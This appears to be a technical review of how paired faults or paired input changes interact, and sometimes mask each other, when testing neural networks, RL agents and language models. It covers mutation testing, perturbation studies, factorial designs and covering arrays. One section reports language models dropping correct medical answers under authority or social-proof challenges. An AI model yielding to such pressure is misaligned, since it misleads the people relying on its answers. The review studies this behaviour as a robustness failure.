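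That makes 12 pairs under R, 6 of them subsuming, and 23 under DtR, 16 of them subsuming. The six LunarLander pairs under R also appear under DtR, so there are 29 different pairs, which required training 580 agents. The missing combinations had fewer than two suitable faults.

Every pair was killed by at least one environment. Tambon and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from their classification. They found no decoupled subsuming pairs, so each subsuming pair shares at least one killing environment with its parts. For the other pairs, at least as many environments kill the pair as kill its parts, and at least one environment kills each part. The totals also match the number of pairs that the selected faults can form, excluding those that would give one network two different activation functions, so no pair is missing from the count.

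This comes close to measuring what matters, the share of killable pairs that survive a suite adequate for single faults. The environments are adequate for the faults in these pairs by construction, and none of the 29 pairs survived. But with so few pairs, a true rate of nearly 10% would be compatible with the result even if the pairs were independent, whereas the Java experiment by Gopinath and colleagues put the upper limit near 0.27%.

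But these pairs were a harder test than random pairs from a large library. Each fault already went undetected in at least one environment, and both affected the same agent's training, so they could easily interact. However, the study did not test a faulty grader, since every environment scored the agents correctly.

Masking on individual tests looks much more common in AI systems than in ordinary software. Whenever a pair is subsuming, at least one environment that detects one of its faults does not detect the pair. Pairs were subsuming in 22 of the 35 results, compared with 56 of 1,126 pairs in the Java experiment.

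Two of the CartPole pairs show how this could make a smaller suite miss a pair. They are strongly subsuming, meaning that every environment that kills the pair also kills each fault alone. Three of the four environments kill each fault alone, so at most two kill the pair. For either pair, a team that trimmed its suite to save computing time could therefore keep only one or two environments that kill both single faults but miss the pair, which is the problem Wah described.

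Noise could explain some of this, though. Suppose that fault A, fault B and the pair each have a 50% chance of crossing the kill threshold in any environment, and that these outcomes are independent. Out of eight environments, an average of four kill the pair and six kill at least one of the single faults. The pair then looks subsuming even though neither fault masks the other. Selecting faults that some environments kill and others don't makes this more likely, because such faults are often close to the threshold.

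With 20 agents in each group, a difference must be about 0.9 standard deviations for an ordinary two-group comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Differences between 0.5 and 0.9 are large enough to count as a kill but may come out as inconclusive, and the study's table of single-fault results groups inconclusive results with "not killed". A useful control would have been to train a second batch of agents with fault A alone and treat the two batches as if they had different faults. Without this control, the 22 subsuming results show that detections disappear when faults are combined, but not how many disappear because of masking.

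### Fewer mutants instead of more faults

Other researchers have used second-order mutants to make testing more efficient. Li, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How higher order mutant testing performs for deep learning models*, evaluated whether these mutants improve the effectiveness and efficiency of tests. According to Ahmed and Makedonski's summary, they found that certain second-order mutants can represent several first-order ones, which leaves fewer mutants to run. This works if the pair is strongly subsuming, since the second-order mutant can then replace both first-order mutants.

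We can't infer from this finding how often pairs escape detection, because a search for strongly subsuming pairs leaves out those that no test kills. In their summaries, Ahmed and his coauthors don't report what share of killable pairs survived a suite adequate for single faults.

More recent work on choosing mutants for deep learning mostly covers single faults and focuses mainly on how much computation testing takes. In one experiment that Ahmed and Makedonski describe, nearly 5,000 mutants of three networks took about three weeks to test on a powerful server. If each network had the same number of mutants, there would be more than four million pairs of mutants from the same network, and testing them all at that speed would take nearly half a century.

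Grouping similar mutants and testing one from each group can save time. *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing* (2025) reports that this made testing 28.38% faster on 14 networks, with an average error of 0.72% in the mutation score. That is accurate enough for comparing test suites on single faults. But if masked pairs are as rare as they seem to be in Java libraries, an error of this size could hide all of them.

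Lyons and Ghanbari (2025), in *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*, also tried mutating whole groups of similar neurons at once, which in effect produces higher-order mutants. The average error in the mutation score was −26.84%, compared with 1.96% when they instead grouped mutants they had already generated. The negative error presumably means the score was too low. Changes within a group may partly cancel, but a group also counts as one mutant however many neurons it contains, which alone can shift the score. The experiment measures the error introduced by grouping and cannot separate masking from the change in counting.

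Ahmed and Makedonski choose mutants by quality. They want mutants that are hard to kill and that tests detect in much the same pattern as real faults, and their selection reduced the number of mutants by up to 55.6% while preserving typical levels of both qualities. It ranks settings of single operators, such as different wrong learning rates. Their measure of how hard a mutant is to kill is

$$IQ = (1-S)(1-\bar C),$$

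where $S$ is the average probability that a test input kills the mutant, and $\bar C$ measures how easily the inputs that kill it also kill other mutants. If no input ever kills the mutant, the formula doesn't apply and the quality is zero.

Under this measure, a masked pair that never differed from the original on the test inputs would score zero, and the selection would discard it as useless. But randomness in training makes such perfect agreement unlikely. If a masked pair misclassifies 1% of the inputs by chance, and those inputs kill the average mutant 20% of the time, its quality is 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.79, and it looks like an excellent hard mutant.

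*TensorMutation* aims for the realism of pre-training mutation without retraining the model for each fault. Ahmed and colleagues trained a second network on more than 25,000 examples of how a fault in the training program changed a model's weights. Given a new model and a fault, this network predicts the change in weights, and the tester applies it directly. On 12 programs with real faults, the predicted mutants resembled those faults significantly more closely than mutants from an older post-training tool did. They were not significantly closer than random changes of the same size, so it isn't clear how much the predicted direction of the change contributes.

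Each prediction is for one fault. Adding two predicted changes to estimate the effect of a pair would take little compute, but it would assume that the faults do not interact during training. A wrong learning rate and a wrong batch size might compensate for each other in a real training run, and the sum of two separate predictions would not show this.

It is also uncertain whether combining mutants makes them more realistic. *Learning from Mutants* (2026) repeats the argument that higher-order mutants simulate real software faults better than single ones. In earlier work on ordinary programs, Ahmed and colleagues found that even chains of hand-designed mutations failed to reproduce most real faults. Both claims can be true, since a pair of small edits may resemble a real bug more than one edit does without resembling it closely.

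### Language models and agents

No study found by late 2026 scores a language model's or agent's test suite on second-order mutants. This finding rests mainly on the literature about mutation testing for deep learning, and relevant experiments may exist under other names, such as combined prompt edits or multiple tool failures. *Learning from Mutants* combines language models with higher-order mutation, but it uses mutated programs to teach small models to write loop invariants (statements that remain true on every pass through a loop), not to score a language model's test suite.

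The gap is a little surprising, because pairs are easier to make for agents that use prompts and tools than for the networks in these experiments. Tambon and colleagues had to train 20 new agents for each pair, whereas a tester can make a second-order mutant without any training by deleting an instruction from a prompt and breaking a tool. Repeated runs still cost money, which is one reason Kahani and Bagherzadeh gave for leaving pairs to future work.

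The reinforcement-learning result is a poor substitute for such an experiment. Those agents learned their behavior with both faults present, so training could have compensated for them. A language model in an agent usually stays the same when its prompt and tools change, so it has to cope with the faults during the task. It may work around them in a way that hides them, for example by answering from memory when a tool is missing, or it may fail more obviously. We can't tell from the 29 pairs from CartPole and LunarLander which is more common.

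## Do two changes to the input cancel, add up or amplify in language models?

Although nobody seems to have scored a language model's test suite on paired faults, several groups have made two changes to a model's input at once. Together, the two changes usually did more damage than either did alone, but often less than the sum of their separate effects. They rarely brought the total score back to normal. On individual questions, one change sometimes undid the damage of the other, and in one experiment this was common.

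Most suites of input changes never test pairs. CheckList (2020) set the pattern of testing language software with one controlled change at a time. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a current suite of this kind for AI agents. It changes the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work or the tool descriptions, and in each place it removes information, adds irrelevant information or inserts something false, which makes 12 families of changes. Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, once unchanged and once per family. On average they lost 21.8% of their original score on one benchmark and 26.4% on the other. A separate language model rejects any altered task unless exactly one of the four places has changed, so a pair that affects two places could never enter the suite. The paper names compound noise as future work. Testing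 all 66 pairs of the 12 families would take 1,650 runs per model and benchmark instead of 300.

### Three ways to judge a joint effect

Researchers who test paired changes don't all mean the same thing by "amplify" or "sub-additive". Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. Change A alone makes 40 of those answers wrong, and change B alone also makes 40 wrong, with 20 in common. Applied together, the changes make exactly 60 answers wrong, the same ones that A or B makes wrong alone.

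Together, A and B spoil 60 questions. This is more than the 40 that each spoils alone but less than their sum of 80, so the combined effect is sub-additive. We should expect 60 if we count each question that A or B alone spoils only once.

A little bookkeeping shows which part of this is masking. Take the questions that the model gets right without any change, and express each of the following as a share of all questions:

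- $o$ (overlap): each change spoils the question alone.
- $m$ (masked): at least one change spoils the question alone, but the model gets it right with both.
- $s$ (synergistic): neither change spoils the question alone, but the model gets it wrong with both.

Adding the two separate losses counts the overlapping questions twice. The joint loss leaves out the masked questions and includes the synergistic ones. The interaction contrast (the result with both changes, minus the result with each alone, plus the result with neither) is therefore

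$$IC = o + m - s.$$

Questions that a change turns from wrong to right add similar terms with the signs reversed. In the example, the contrast of 0.20 comes entirely from overlap. But the contrast can be zero despite a good deal of masking if equally many questions newly fail.

If a model's total score is higher with both changes than with one of them alone, the model must have answered some questions wrong with that one change and right with both.

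### Second-language English with typos

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, combined second-language English with typing errors, which often occur together in real messages. One program rewrote prompts as beginners in English with eight first languages might write them, and another added typing errors at three rates. They tested ChatGPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, on six benchmarks, with neither change, each change alone and both. They measured interaction as the sum of the two separate drops in score minus the joint drop, which is algebraically equal to the interaction contrast.

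On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, there are 96 combinations of model, first language and typo rate. In 95 of them, the score with both changes was lower than with either change alone, and in the other it was higher by a tenth of a point, so the damage was always visible in the total score.

How far the joint damage falls short of the sum depends on the model. For prompts in the style of an Arabic speaker with the heaviest typos, the contrast for LLaMA, in percentage points, is

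$$42.1 - 47.6 - 50.1 + 69.2 = +13.6.$$

For Qwen it is only +0.8, so the two effects nearly add up.

The LLaMA figure may be unreliable, because the model's clean score of 69.2 is identical to Qwen's and falls by 10.5 points at the lightest typo rate, where the other three models lose at most 2. If the 69.2 is a copying error, the contrast is wrong too. Comparing the lightest typo rate with the heaviest avoids using the clean score. The extra typos lower LLaMA's score by 8.6 points in standard English and 4.7 points in the Arabic speaker's version, so the damage is still sub-additive, but by only 3.9 points over this range. The ChatGPT-5.2 results are also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues report an average contrast of 0.108 on MMLU, or almost 11 points, but their published accuracies give roughly zero.

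The other two benchmarks with fixed answers showed less interaction. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the average contrast was 0.001. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it was small but positive for every model.

Results varied more on open-ended tasks. On AlpacaFarm, where a judge model chooses between the tested model's answer and a reference answer, the average contrast was negative for all four models, meaning that the two changes together did more damage on average than the sum of their separate effects. The ChatGPT-5.2 results come closest to showing a synergistic pair. The heaviest typos alone lowered its win rate by less than one point and second-language English alone lowered it by 6.4 points, while the interaction lowered it by about 5 more points on average. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores conversations, the contrast was −0.208 for ChatGPT-5.2 and +0.123 for Qwen,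 whose scores on unchanged input were 4.4 and 3.7 respectively.

Qwen's result on IFEval, which checks by fixed rules whether a model follows instructions, contradicts the general finding that two changes do more damage than one. Its average contrast was 0.098, but second-language English alone lowered its score by only 0.065. The loss from both changes together must therefore have been about 3 points smaller than the loss from typos alone. Qwen evidently passed some prompts with both changes that it failed with typos only. The models sampled their answers at random, so chance may explain part of this.

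### How a floor makes damage sub-additive

Damage can be sub-additive even if neither change counteracts the other, because a question that the model would miss under either change alone counts as only one error when both are applied. Guessing also limits how far accuracy can fall. On questions with four options, a model that understands nothing still gets about 25% right.

The LLaMA result shows how much this can explain. The clean score of 69.2 is 44.2 points above guessing. Second-language English alone leaves 22.6 of those points, and typos alone leave 25.1. If the two changes damage questions independently, the score with both should be

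$$25 + 44.2 \times \frac{22.6}{44.2} \times \frac{25.1}{44.2} \approx 37.8.$$

Adding the two drops predicts a score of 28.5, but the actual score was 42.1, a difference of 13.6 points. About 9.3 of those points come from the floor and from the overlap expected when the two changes cause errors independently. The remaining 4.3 points may mean that both changes tend to cause errors on the same hard questions, that some questions missed under one change are answered correctly under both, or that the clean score is wrong.

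This kind of sub-additivity hides nothing from an evaluation suite, since LLaMA still loses 27 points. It can look like masking on individual questions, though, because a model that both changes have reduced to guessing will get about one question in four right by luck, including some that it got wrong with only one change.

Near the top of a scale, the distortion goes the other way. A model that wins 92% of its comparisons can get somewhat worse and still win nearly all of them, so the first change appears to do little harm and the second appears to do a lot. This effect explains little of ChatGPT-5.2's result on AlpacaFarm, where the contrast was −0.051. If each change lowered the log-odds of winning by a fixed amount, the contrast would be about −0.006.

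### Pairs of edits to multiple-choice questions

Wu and Liu (2025), in *AutoEvoEval*, concluded that two edits together often reduce performance more than the sum of their separate effects. They tested eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 237 world-history questions from MMLU. Each single edit adds unrelated options, adds plausible wrong options, reassigns the option letters, or reorders the options. The table shows the average drops in percentage points for the five combinations they tried. The sums and contrasts are calculated from their results.

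| Pair of edits | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated options, twice | 7.9 | 6.8 | +1.1 |
| Unrelated options, then new letters | 7.9 | 8.6 | −0.7 |
| Unrelated options, then new order | 6.8 | 9.5 | −2.7 |
| Plausible wrong options, then unrelated options | 11.4 | 8.6 | +2.8 |
| Plausible wrong options, twice | 15.0 | 7.9 | +7.1 |

On these averages, the joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops for two of the five pairs. For individual models, it does so in 18 of 40 cases, a few of them by only one or two questions. Both pairs that exceed the sum add options and then change the letters or the order. Wu and Liu suggest that such a pair disturbs both the content of the question and the layout that the model may rely on. A second round of plausible wrong options adds almost nothing to the drop from the first, probably because the same questions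 are vulnerable to both.

Each kind of joint effect occurs in at least one model. The first two rows below come from the experiment with second-language English and typos, and the last two come from the one that added unrelated options and reassigned the letters.

| Model | First change | Second change | Both | Contrast | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −13.9 | −6.6 | −19.7 | +0.8 | nearly additive |
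| LLaMA-3-8B | −21.6 | −19.1 | −27.1 | +13.6 | sub-additive |
| Mistral-small | −1.3 | 0.0 | −8.0 | −6.8 | synergistic |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.8 | −1.7 | +1.3 | +3.8 | masking, if real |

DeepSeek-R1 fits the definition of masking, because each edit alone lowers its score and the two together don't. But the edits lower the score by only two and four questions separately, and raise it by three together. If the four scores varied independently, the standard error of the contrast would be about five points. Using the same questions each time reduces this error, but we can't calculate by how much from the total scores alone. The DeepSeek-R1 result and Mistral-small's 16 questions are therefore only suggestive.

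Reordering the options alone raised Mistral-small's score by 3.4 points, while unrelated options alone lowered it by 1.3. If these effects added up, the two changes together would raise the score by 2.1 points, but they lowered it by 7.2. Two changes with opposite effects therefore don't necessarily cancel when combined.

In nine of the 40 cases, accuracy dropped less with both edits than with the more harmful edit alone, so some questions were answered wrongly with one edit but correctly with both. Six of the nine involved plausible wrong options. With 237 questions, some such reversals would occur by chance.

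Wu and Liu also applied five structural edits in a chain, which lowered accuracy by 52.9 points on average, compared with 45.6 for the sum of the separate drops. DeepSeek-R1 again showed the opposite pattern. It lost only 6.8 points, although one of the five edits, inserting stray characters, lowered its accuracy by 9.7 points alone. One possible reason is that the next edit in the chain replaces the correct option with "None of the above", which deletes any stray characters in that option and so can mask the earlier edit.

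### The order of the changes

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of edits to MMLU questions on one model, Qwen3-8B, and ensured that the second edit did not overwrite the first. The edits included typos, merged and split words, extra spaces, and quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. Combining edits generally lowered accuracy further, in some cases by up to about 45%. Some pairs in the paper's heatmap counteracted each other, but this was rare.

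The effect of the same two edits could also change considerably with their order. This is plausible because typos added after a word is split fall on its fragments, while a split made after the typos divides a word that is already misspelled. The model's answers involved no random sampling, but the edits did, so part of the difference may be due to where the typos happened to fall.

The check against overwriting makes the experiment cleaner, but it also excludes the simplest way for one edit to mask another, which is to undo it. For example, if one edit merges "greater than" into a single word, the next could restore the original text by splitting that word in the right place.

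Romanou and colleagues compare the effect of each pair with the effects of the single edits, not with the sum of those effects. The 45% drop therefore shows that the worst pairs do far more damage than one edit, but not that they do more than the two edits' separate effects added together. The drop may also be close to the most the model could lose. If it is in percentage points and Qwen3-8B started at a little over 70%, the worst pair reduced its score to the level of guessing.

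### Changes in successive turns

*Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) spread the changes over a conversation, whereas the experiments described so far made both before the model answered. A model first answered one of 1,273 medical exam questions, and the user then challenged the answer. The user might say that a senior clinician favored a particular wrong option ("authority") or that several colleagues had chosen it ("social proof"). Other challenges supplied background text, such as a misleading passage that the user claimed to have found. The paper tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and two sizes of MedGemma, a medical model.

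Single challenges sharply reduced some models' accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 91.2% to 69.0% after social proof, 54.0% after authority and 13.5% after the misleading passage. The last figure is well below the 25% expected from guessing because the passage argues for a specific wrong answer, so misleading changes can push accuracy below chance.

Manczak and colleagues then followed authority or social proof with a second challenge, and in some runs a third. They found that 85% of the combinations were sub-additive. This is stronger evidence of masking than the term "sub-additive" suggests, because they don't compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. Their expected effect counts each question that the model gets wrong after at least one of the separate challenges, so it already allows for overlap. A sub-additive combination must therefore remove more of these errors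 than it adds new ones.

The sequences of three challenges support the same conclusion. Most left the model more accurate than the worst of the three challenges did alone, so some answers that one challenge alone made wrong were right after all three. Accuracy recovered only partly, even for MedGemma 4B, which consistently benefited from further challenges. It did not recover for every pair, since authority followed by the misleading passage made most models worse.

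Unlike a single prompt, a conversation gives the model another chance to answer, and several of the challenges explicitly ask it to reconsider independently. After social proof alone, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0%, up from 92.5% originally, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 91.5%, up from 90.5%. For these models, a message meant as a second fault may have worked partly as a request to check the answer. This resembles the retry that hides a tool's timeout, except that here the recovered answer is right.

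### Which pairs the researchers chose

These experiments disagree partly because they judge combined damage by different standards. In the example with 80 right answers, the same 60 lost questions would count as amplified damage by the standard of Romanou and colleagues, sub-additive by that of Liu and colleagues and exactly as expected by that of Manczak and colleagues. The standards don't explain every difference, since reassigning letters and adding options can together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, which is the strictest standard of the three, while successive challenges often produce recoveries.

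The choice of changes matters at least as much. The researchers mostly paired changes that do harm, but two changes cancel most easily in the total score when one raises it and the other lowers it, as the lenient grader and the weaker model did. Wu and Liu's 22 edits include both kinds. Averaged over four subjects and eight models, padding the options with unrelated information raised accuracy by 9.4 points, and inserting stray characters lowered it by 11.1. If these effects added up, the pair would lower accuracy by only 1.7 points. But Wu and Liu chose the edits for their pair experiment from those that had lowered accuracy, so this pair is not among the five they tested. Although cancellation in the total score was rare in these experiments, it may therefore not be rare for pairs in general.

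Xu and colleagues tested changes to an agent's input one at a time. They found that two changes to the same part of the input, such as the tool descriptions, tend to harm more of the same tasks than two changes of the same type to different parts. Pairs of changes to the same part should therefore be more sub-additive, even without masking, but the study didn't test any pairs.

### Cancellation on single questions

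The average effect of two changes can look additive even when they mask each other on many individual questions. Suppose change A makes a model answer 10 of 100 questions wrongly, and change B does the same for 10 others. With both changes, the model gets 5 of these 20 questions right again but fails 5 new ones. The joint loss is still 20, the sum of the separate losses, so the interaction contrast is zero even though a quarter of the original failures have disappeared. A suite that compares every answer would still detect the pair through the 15 remaining failures and the 5 new ones, but a suite trimmed to one question per change could miss it if both questions are among the 5 that recovered.

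Even a single edit can change many answers in ways that offset each other. When Wu and Liu reworded the questions, 9% of GPT-4's right answers across their subjects became wrong, but on the history questions it got only one fewer right in total. Two edits create more opportunities for changes to offset each other.

An existing kind of experiment is enough to count the masked questions. Romanou and colleagues already arrange their results in one row per question and one column per edit, to separate hard questions from sensitive ones. Adding a column for each pair of edits would show how many questions belong to $o$, $m$ and $s$. Models that sample their answers would also need a second run with each single edit, the control missing from the reinforcement-learning experiment.

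## How can a suite be extended to catch masked pairs without running every pair?

Kahani and Bagherzadeh needed an average of about 27 agent runs per mutant. At that rate, testing all 595 pairs of faults at the airline service desk would take roughly 16,000 runs. The real figure is probably higher, because a pair can also affect tests that they would have skipped. Running all 13 tests three times takes 39 runs per version of the workflow, or about 23,000 runs for the pairs, compared with 1,365 for the 35 single faults. Their largest workflow has 167 tests, so each pair there would take 501 runs.

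Teams can avoid running every pair by testing a few suspicious pairs thoroughly, putting many changes into each version, searching for the pairs that are hardest to catch, or improving the checks so that they miss fewer pairs.

### Factorial designs

The most informative experiment on two changes is a factorial design, which runs the same tests with neither change, with each alone, and with both. The interaction contrast is calculated from these four results. Comparing them test by test shows which tests fail with one fault but pass when the second is added.

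An example from *M$^3$-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, shows why the test-by-test comparison is essential. Suppose such a model answers four requests correctly, and a tester then changes the image, the question or both. The last two columns show alternative outcomes of changing both.

| Request | Image changed | Question changed | Both, outcome 1 | Both, outcome 2 |
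|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Accuracy is 50% in every column. Wan and Wang use the example to show that you can't tell from averages whether the joint change breaks request 1, the only request that passes under each change alone. The example also contains masking, which they don't discuss. In outcome 2, requests 2 and 3 each fail under one of the changes alone but pass when both are applied together.

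Each extra pair needs only one new version, because all pairs share the results for the original system and the single faults. But if the result is a pass rate, measuring an interaction combines four noisy rates, while a simple comparison uses two, so equal precision takes twice as many runs per version. Detecting a 10-point drop took about 317 runs on each of two versions. Detecting a 10-point interaction would take roughly 630 runs on each of four versions, or about 2,500 for a single pair. Testing all 595 pairs would take around 400,000 runs, even with shared results.

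Factorial designs are best kept for pairs of faults that evaluators have reason to suspect of masking each other. Good candidates are faults in two components, one of which processes the other's output, such as a tool and its retry logic, an agent and its reviewer, or a model and its grader.

### Packing pairs into a covering array

A full factorial design tests every combination of changes, so ten on/off changes require 1,024 versions, and each additional one doubles that number. A covering array is a much smaller set of versions in which every combination of values of any two factors still appears at least once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with two three-valued factors and two two-valued factors, in which nine of the 36 possible combinations are enough to cover every pair of values. Free tools such as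 ACTS and PICT generate these arrays.

For ten on/off changes, six versions are enough. In this array, 1 means that the change is present.

| Version | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
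| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each change appears in three of versions 2 to 6, and no two changes appear in the same three. Any two changes appear together in at least one version, because two sets of three versions chosen from five must overlap. Since the sets differ, each change also appears in some version without the other, and version 1 has neither. Five versions can cover at most four on/off changes, so six is the minimum here.

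With eight versions, the same construction covers up to 35 changes, which is the number of single faults at the airline desk. If all the faults could coexist, these eight versions would cover all 595 pairs in 312 runs.

We would learn almost nothing about masking this way. Every version except the first would contain 20 faults, and the suite would fail on all of those versions. Covering arrays work well when most combinations are harmless and a rare one causes a visible failure. A masked pair makes failures disappear, which nobody would notice among the failures from the 18 other faults. If we allow only two faults per version, each version covers one pair, so we would have to run every pair.

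Arrays are more useful against masking when the fault is already in the system and the tester varies the settings that might hide it. The ten columns could include whether retries are on, whether a reviewer agent is present, and which of two graders is used. A fault that shows up only when two settings have particular values will appear in at least one of the six versions, unless a third setting hides it there.

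The team should then compare the old and new systems under the same settings. In the earlier example, the suite missed the weaker model because the old system had the strict grader and the new one had the lenient grader, and both scored 0.80. The score drops from 0.80 to 0.70 when both systems have the strict grader, and from about 0.867 to 0.80 when both have the lenient one. Testing six versions of each system takes twelve runs of the suite, or 468 agent runs at the airline desk.

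### When one failure spoils the array

An array can also include a pair without testing it. *Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, a Sabancı University project page, describes how this happens in ordinary software when a crash stops the program before it reaches behavior that other options control. We can conclude that the array tested that behavior only if another configuration tests it, or if somebody fixes the crash and repeats the run.

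Suppose that change C in the array above crashes the system immediately. Versions 2, 3 and 6 include C, so they can no longer test the other changes. By the usual count, the array still covers all 45 pairs of changes, but 18 of them no longer run together in any working version. Nine of those don't involve C. For example, A and B appear together only in versions 2 and 3.

Yılmaz, Dumlu and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing masking effects in combinatorial interaction testing*, conjecture that many of the behaviors an array is supposed to exercise go untested for this reason. Their remedy, which they first presented in *Feedback driven adaptive combinatorial testing* (2011), works in rounds:

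1. Run the array and look for failures that may have prevented other behavior from running.
2. Use heuristics to isolate the option settings that probably caused them.
3. Generate a new array that works around those settings, and repeat.

In the example, one more version with A, B, E, F, H and I but not C is enough to recover the nine lost pairs that don't involve C.

The method depends on correctly guessing the cause of a failure, so it can react only after something fails. It can recover pairs that a crash kept from running, but two faults that cancel each other produce no failure, so the method would not generate a new array. Yılmaz and colleagues use "masking" much as Al-Bataineh does, to mean a visible failure that hides other problems.

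Some tests don't apply to every configuration. Yilmaz warns in *Test-aware Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that mishandling these constraints gives testers false confidence about which combinations they have tested. At the airline desk, no test can exercise the seat-change permission while the handoff is missing. A careful team would therefore count a pair as covered by a test only if the log shows that both changes took effect during the run.

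### Combinatorial tests of AI models

Most combinatorial testing of neural networks wasn't designed to catch masked pairs. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes DeepCT, which generates inputs until they cover combinations of neuron activity, and LV-CIT, which covers combinations of labels for images that contain several things. DeepCT can require a lot of computation on large models because there are so many combinations of neurons. *TestifAI* (2026) mentions a method that covers pairs of real-world perturbations, but notes that existing methods aim for diverse inputs and don't model how the interactions affect behavior.

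Wan and Wang measured how well pairwise arrays find joint failures. They took 1,500 questions about images and made five kinds of change to the image, such as blur and noise, and five to the wording, such as typos and the character confusions typical of scanned text. Each kind of change had four strengths, giving 20 image changes, 20 wording changes and 400 combinations of the two. With the single changes and the unchanged input included, each question had 441 versions. Four open models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters answered every version, producing about 2.6 million answers.

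Models answered many questions correctly under each change alone but incorrectly under some combination. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, answered "black" to one question when the image was slightly blurred or the wording had scanning errors, but "brown" when both changes were present. Of the 540 questions that this model answered correctly with the original input and under all 40 single changes, it failed 28.7% under at least one combination. For Qwen3-VL, the share was 25.8% of 658. Fewer than 0.6% of the individual combinations failed, so the average pass rate across them would look excellent.

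These are synergistic failures. They show that passing single changes doesn't guarantee passing pairs, but they aren't masking. The published averages hint at how much can hide behind a total, though. Every image change meets every wording change equally often, so the average interaction contrast is the joint accuracy, minus twice the average single-change accuracy, plus the original accuracy. For Qwen2.5-VL, in percentage points, that is

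$$67.28 - 2 \times 69.38 + 71.47 = -0.01.$$

For the other three models, the contrast lies between 0.00 and −0.09. On average, the effects of the two changes add up almost exactly, even though more than a fifth of the questions that passed under each change alone failed under some combination. Some questions must fail under either change alone, which raises the contrast, and the new failures probably offset this. The same answers could also be used to count the questions that fail under one change and pass under both together, but Wan and Wang count only the new failures.

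They then asked how many of the affected questions a tester would find with only 25 of the 400 combinations per question.

| How the tester chooses 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64 arrays) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 80% | 80% |

Even the best of the 64 arrays found fewer affected questions than simply starting with the strongest changes. This is because the arrays treat the kind of image change, its strength, the kind of wording change and its strength as four separate factors. Pairwise coverage then takes only 25 tests. They include blur combined with scanning errors at some strengths, but the "brown" answer required particular strengths of both, which is a combination of four values. If we instead treat each kind and strength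 together as one value, there are two factors with 20 values each, and pairwise coverage requires all 400 combinations.

The learned order gives the best results, but collecting the answers from the other three models took roughly 330,000 to 420,000 queries, so Wan and Wang recommend it to teams that already have complete results for earlier models. It also isn't clear that the same order would find masked pairs. Strong changes are an obvious place to look for added damage, but a weak change is probably easier to cancel.

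### Stopping at pairs

Even a perfect pairwise array can miss a problem that requires three changes. Testers usually accept this risk because they assume that most failures involve only a few factors, an assumption *TestifAI* states explicitly. The evidence comes from studies that counted how many conditions it took to trigger real failures in ordinary software. The best known is a 2004 study by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, which *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) still cites.

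This argument is reasonable for ordinary software but applies poorly to masked faults in AI systems. An ordinary program tests conditions one by one, whereas a language model processes the whole input together, so the number of factors in a failure may depend mostly on how the tester divides the input. The counts also include only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so they miss faults that hide each other.

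Wong and colleagues found all or many of the strongly subsuming combinations of faults in five small Java programs, and over 90% of them contained at most four faults. In the three programs with figures for this, 98% or 99% of the combinations with more than two faults could be made by adding one fault to another strongly subsuming combination. Pairs are therefore a good place to start, although many of the combinations may be triples. For strict combinations, where at least one test detects every fault alone but misses the combination, the share that could be made by adding one fault to a smaller one ranged from 38% to 100%, depending on the program.

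### Searching for hard pairs

Wong and colleagues used these patterns to design a search that tries the most promising combinations first:

1. Run the suite on every single fault and record which tests kill it.
2. List combinations of up to six faults that are close together in the code.
3. Give each combination a penalty.
4. Run the suite on the combinations in order, starting with the lowest penalty, until the time runs out. After each success, recalculate the penalties.

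The penalty is

$$\text{penalty} = 5 \cdot \text{order} + \text{testDiff} - 15 \cdot \text{isN1}.$$

Here "order" is the number of faults, and "testDiff" is the number of tests that kill some of the faults alone but not all of them. "isN1" is 1 if the combination adds one fault to a strongly subsuming combination the search has already found, and 0 otherwise. If exactly the same tests kill two faults, the pair has a penalty of 10. If three tests kill only one of the two, the penalty is 13. Once the search finds a strongly subsuming pair, a combination that adds a third fault killed by the same tests has a penalty of 15 − 15 = 0, so it moves to the front.

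A Java math library had 103,663 single faults, the most of any program in the evaluation, and therefore more than five billion pairs. In 24 hours the search found 390,533 strongly subsuming combinations, about 61% of those it tried. A genetic search, the previous standard, found none, and neither did trying combinations in a fixed order. But only 2,830 of the 390,533 combinations, less than 1%, were strict, and those are the clearest cases of masking.

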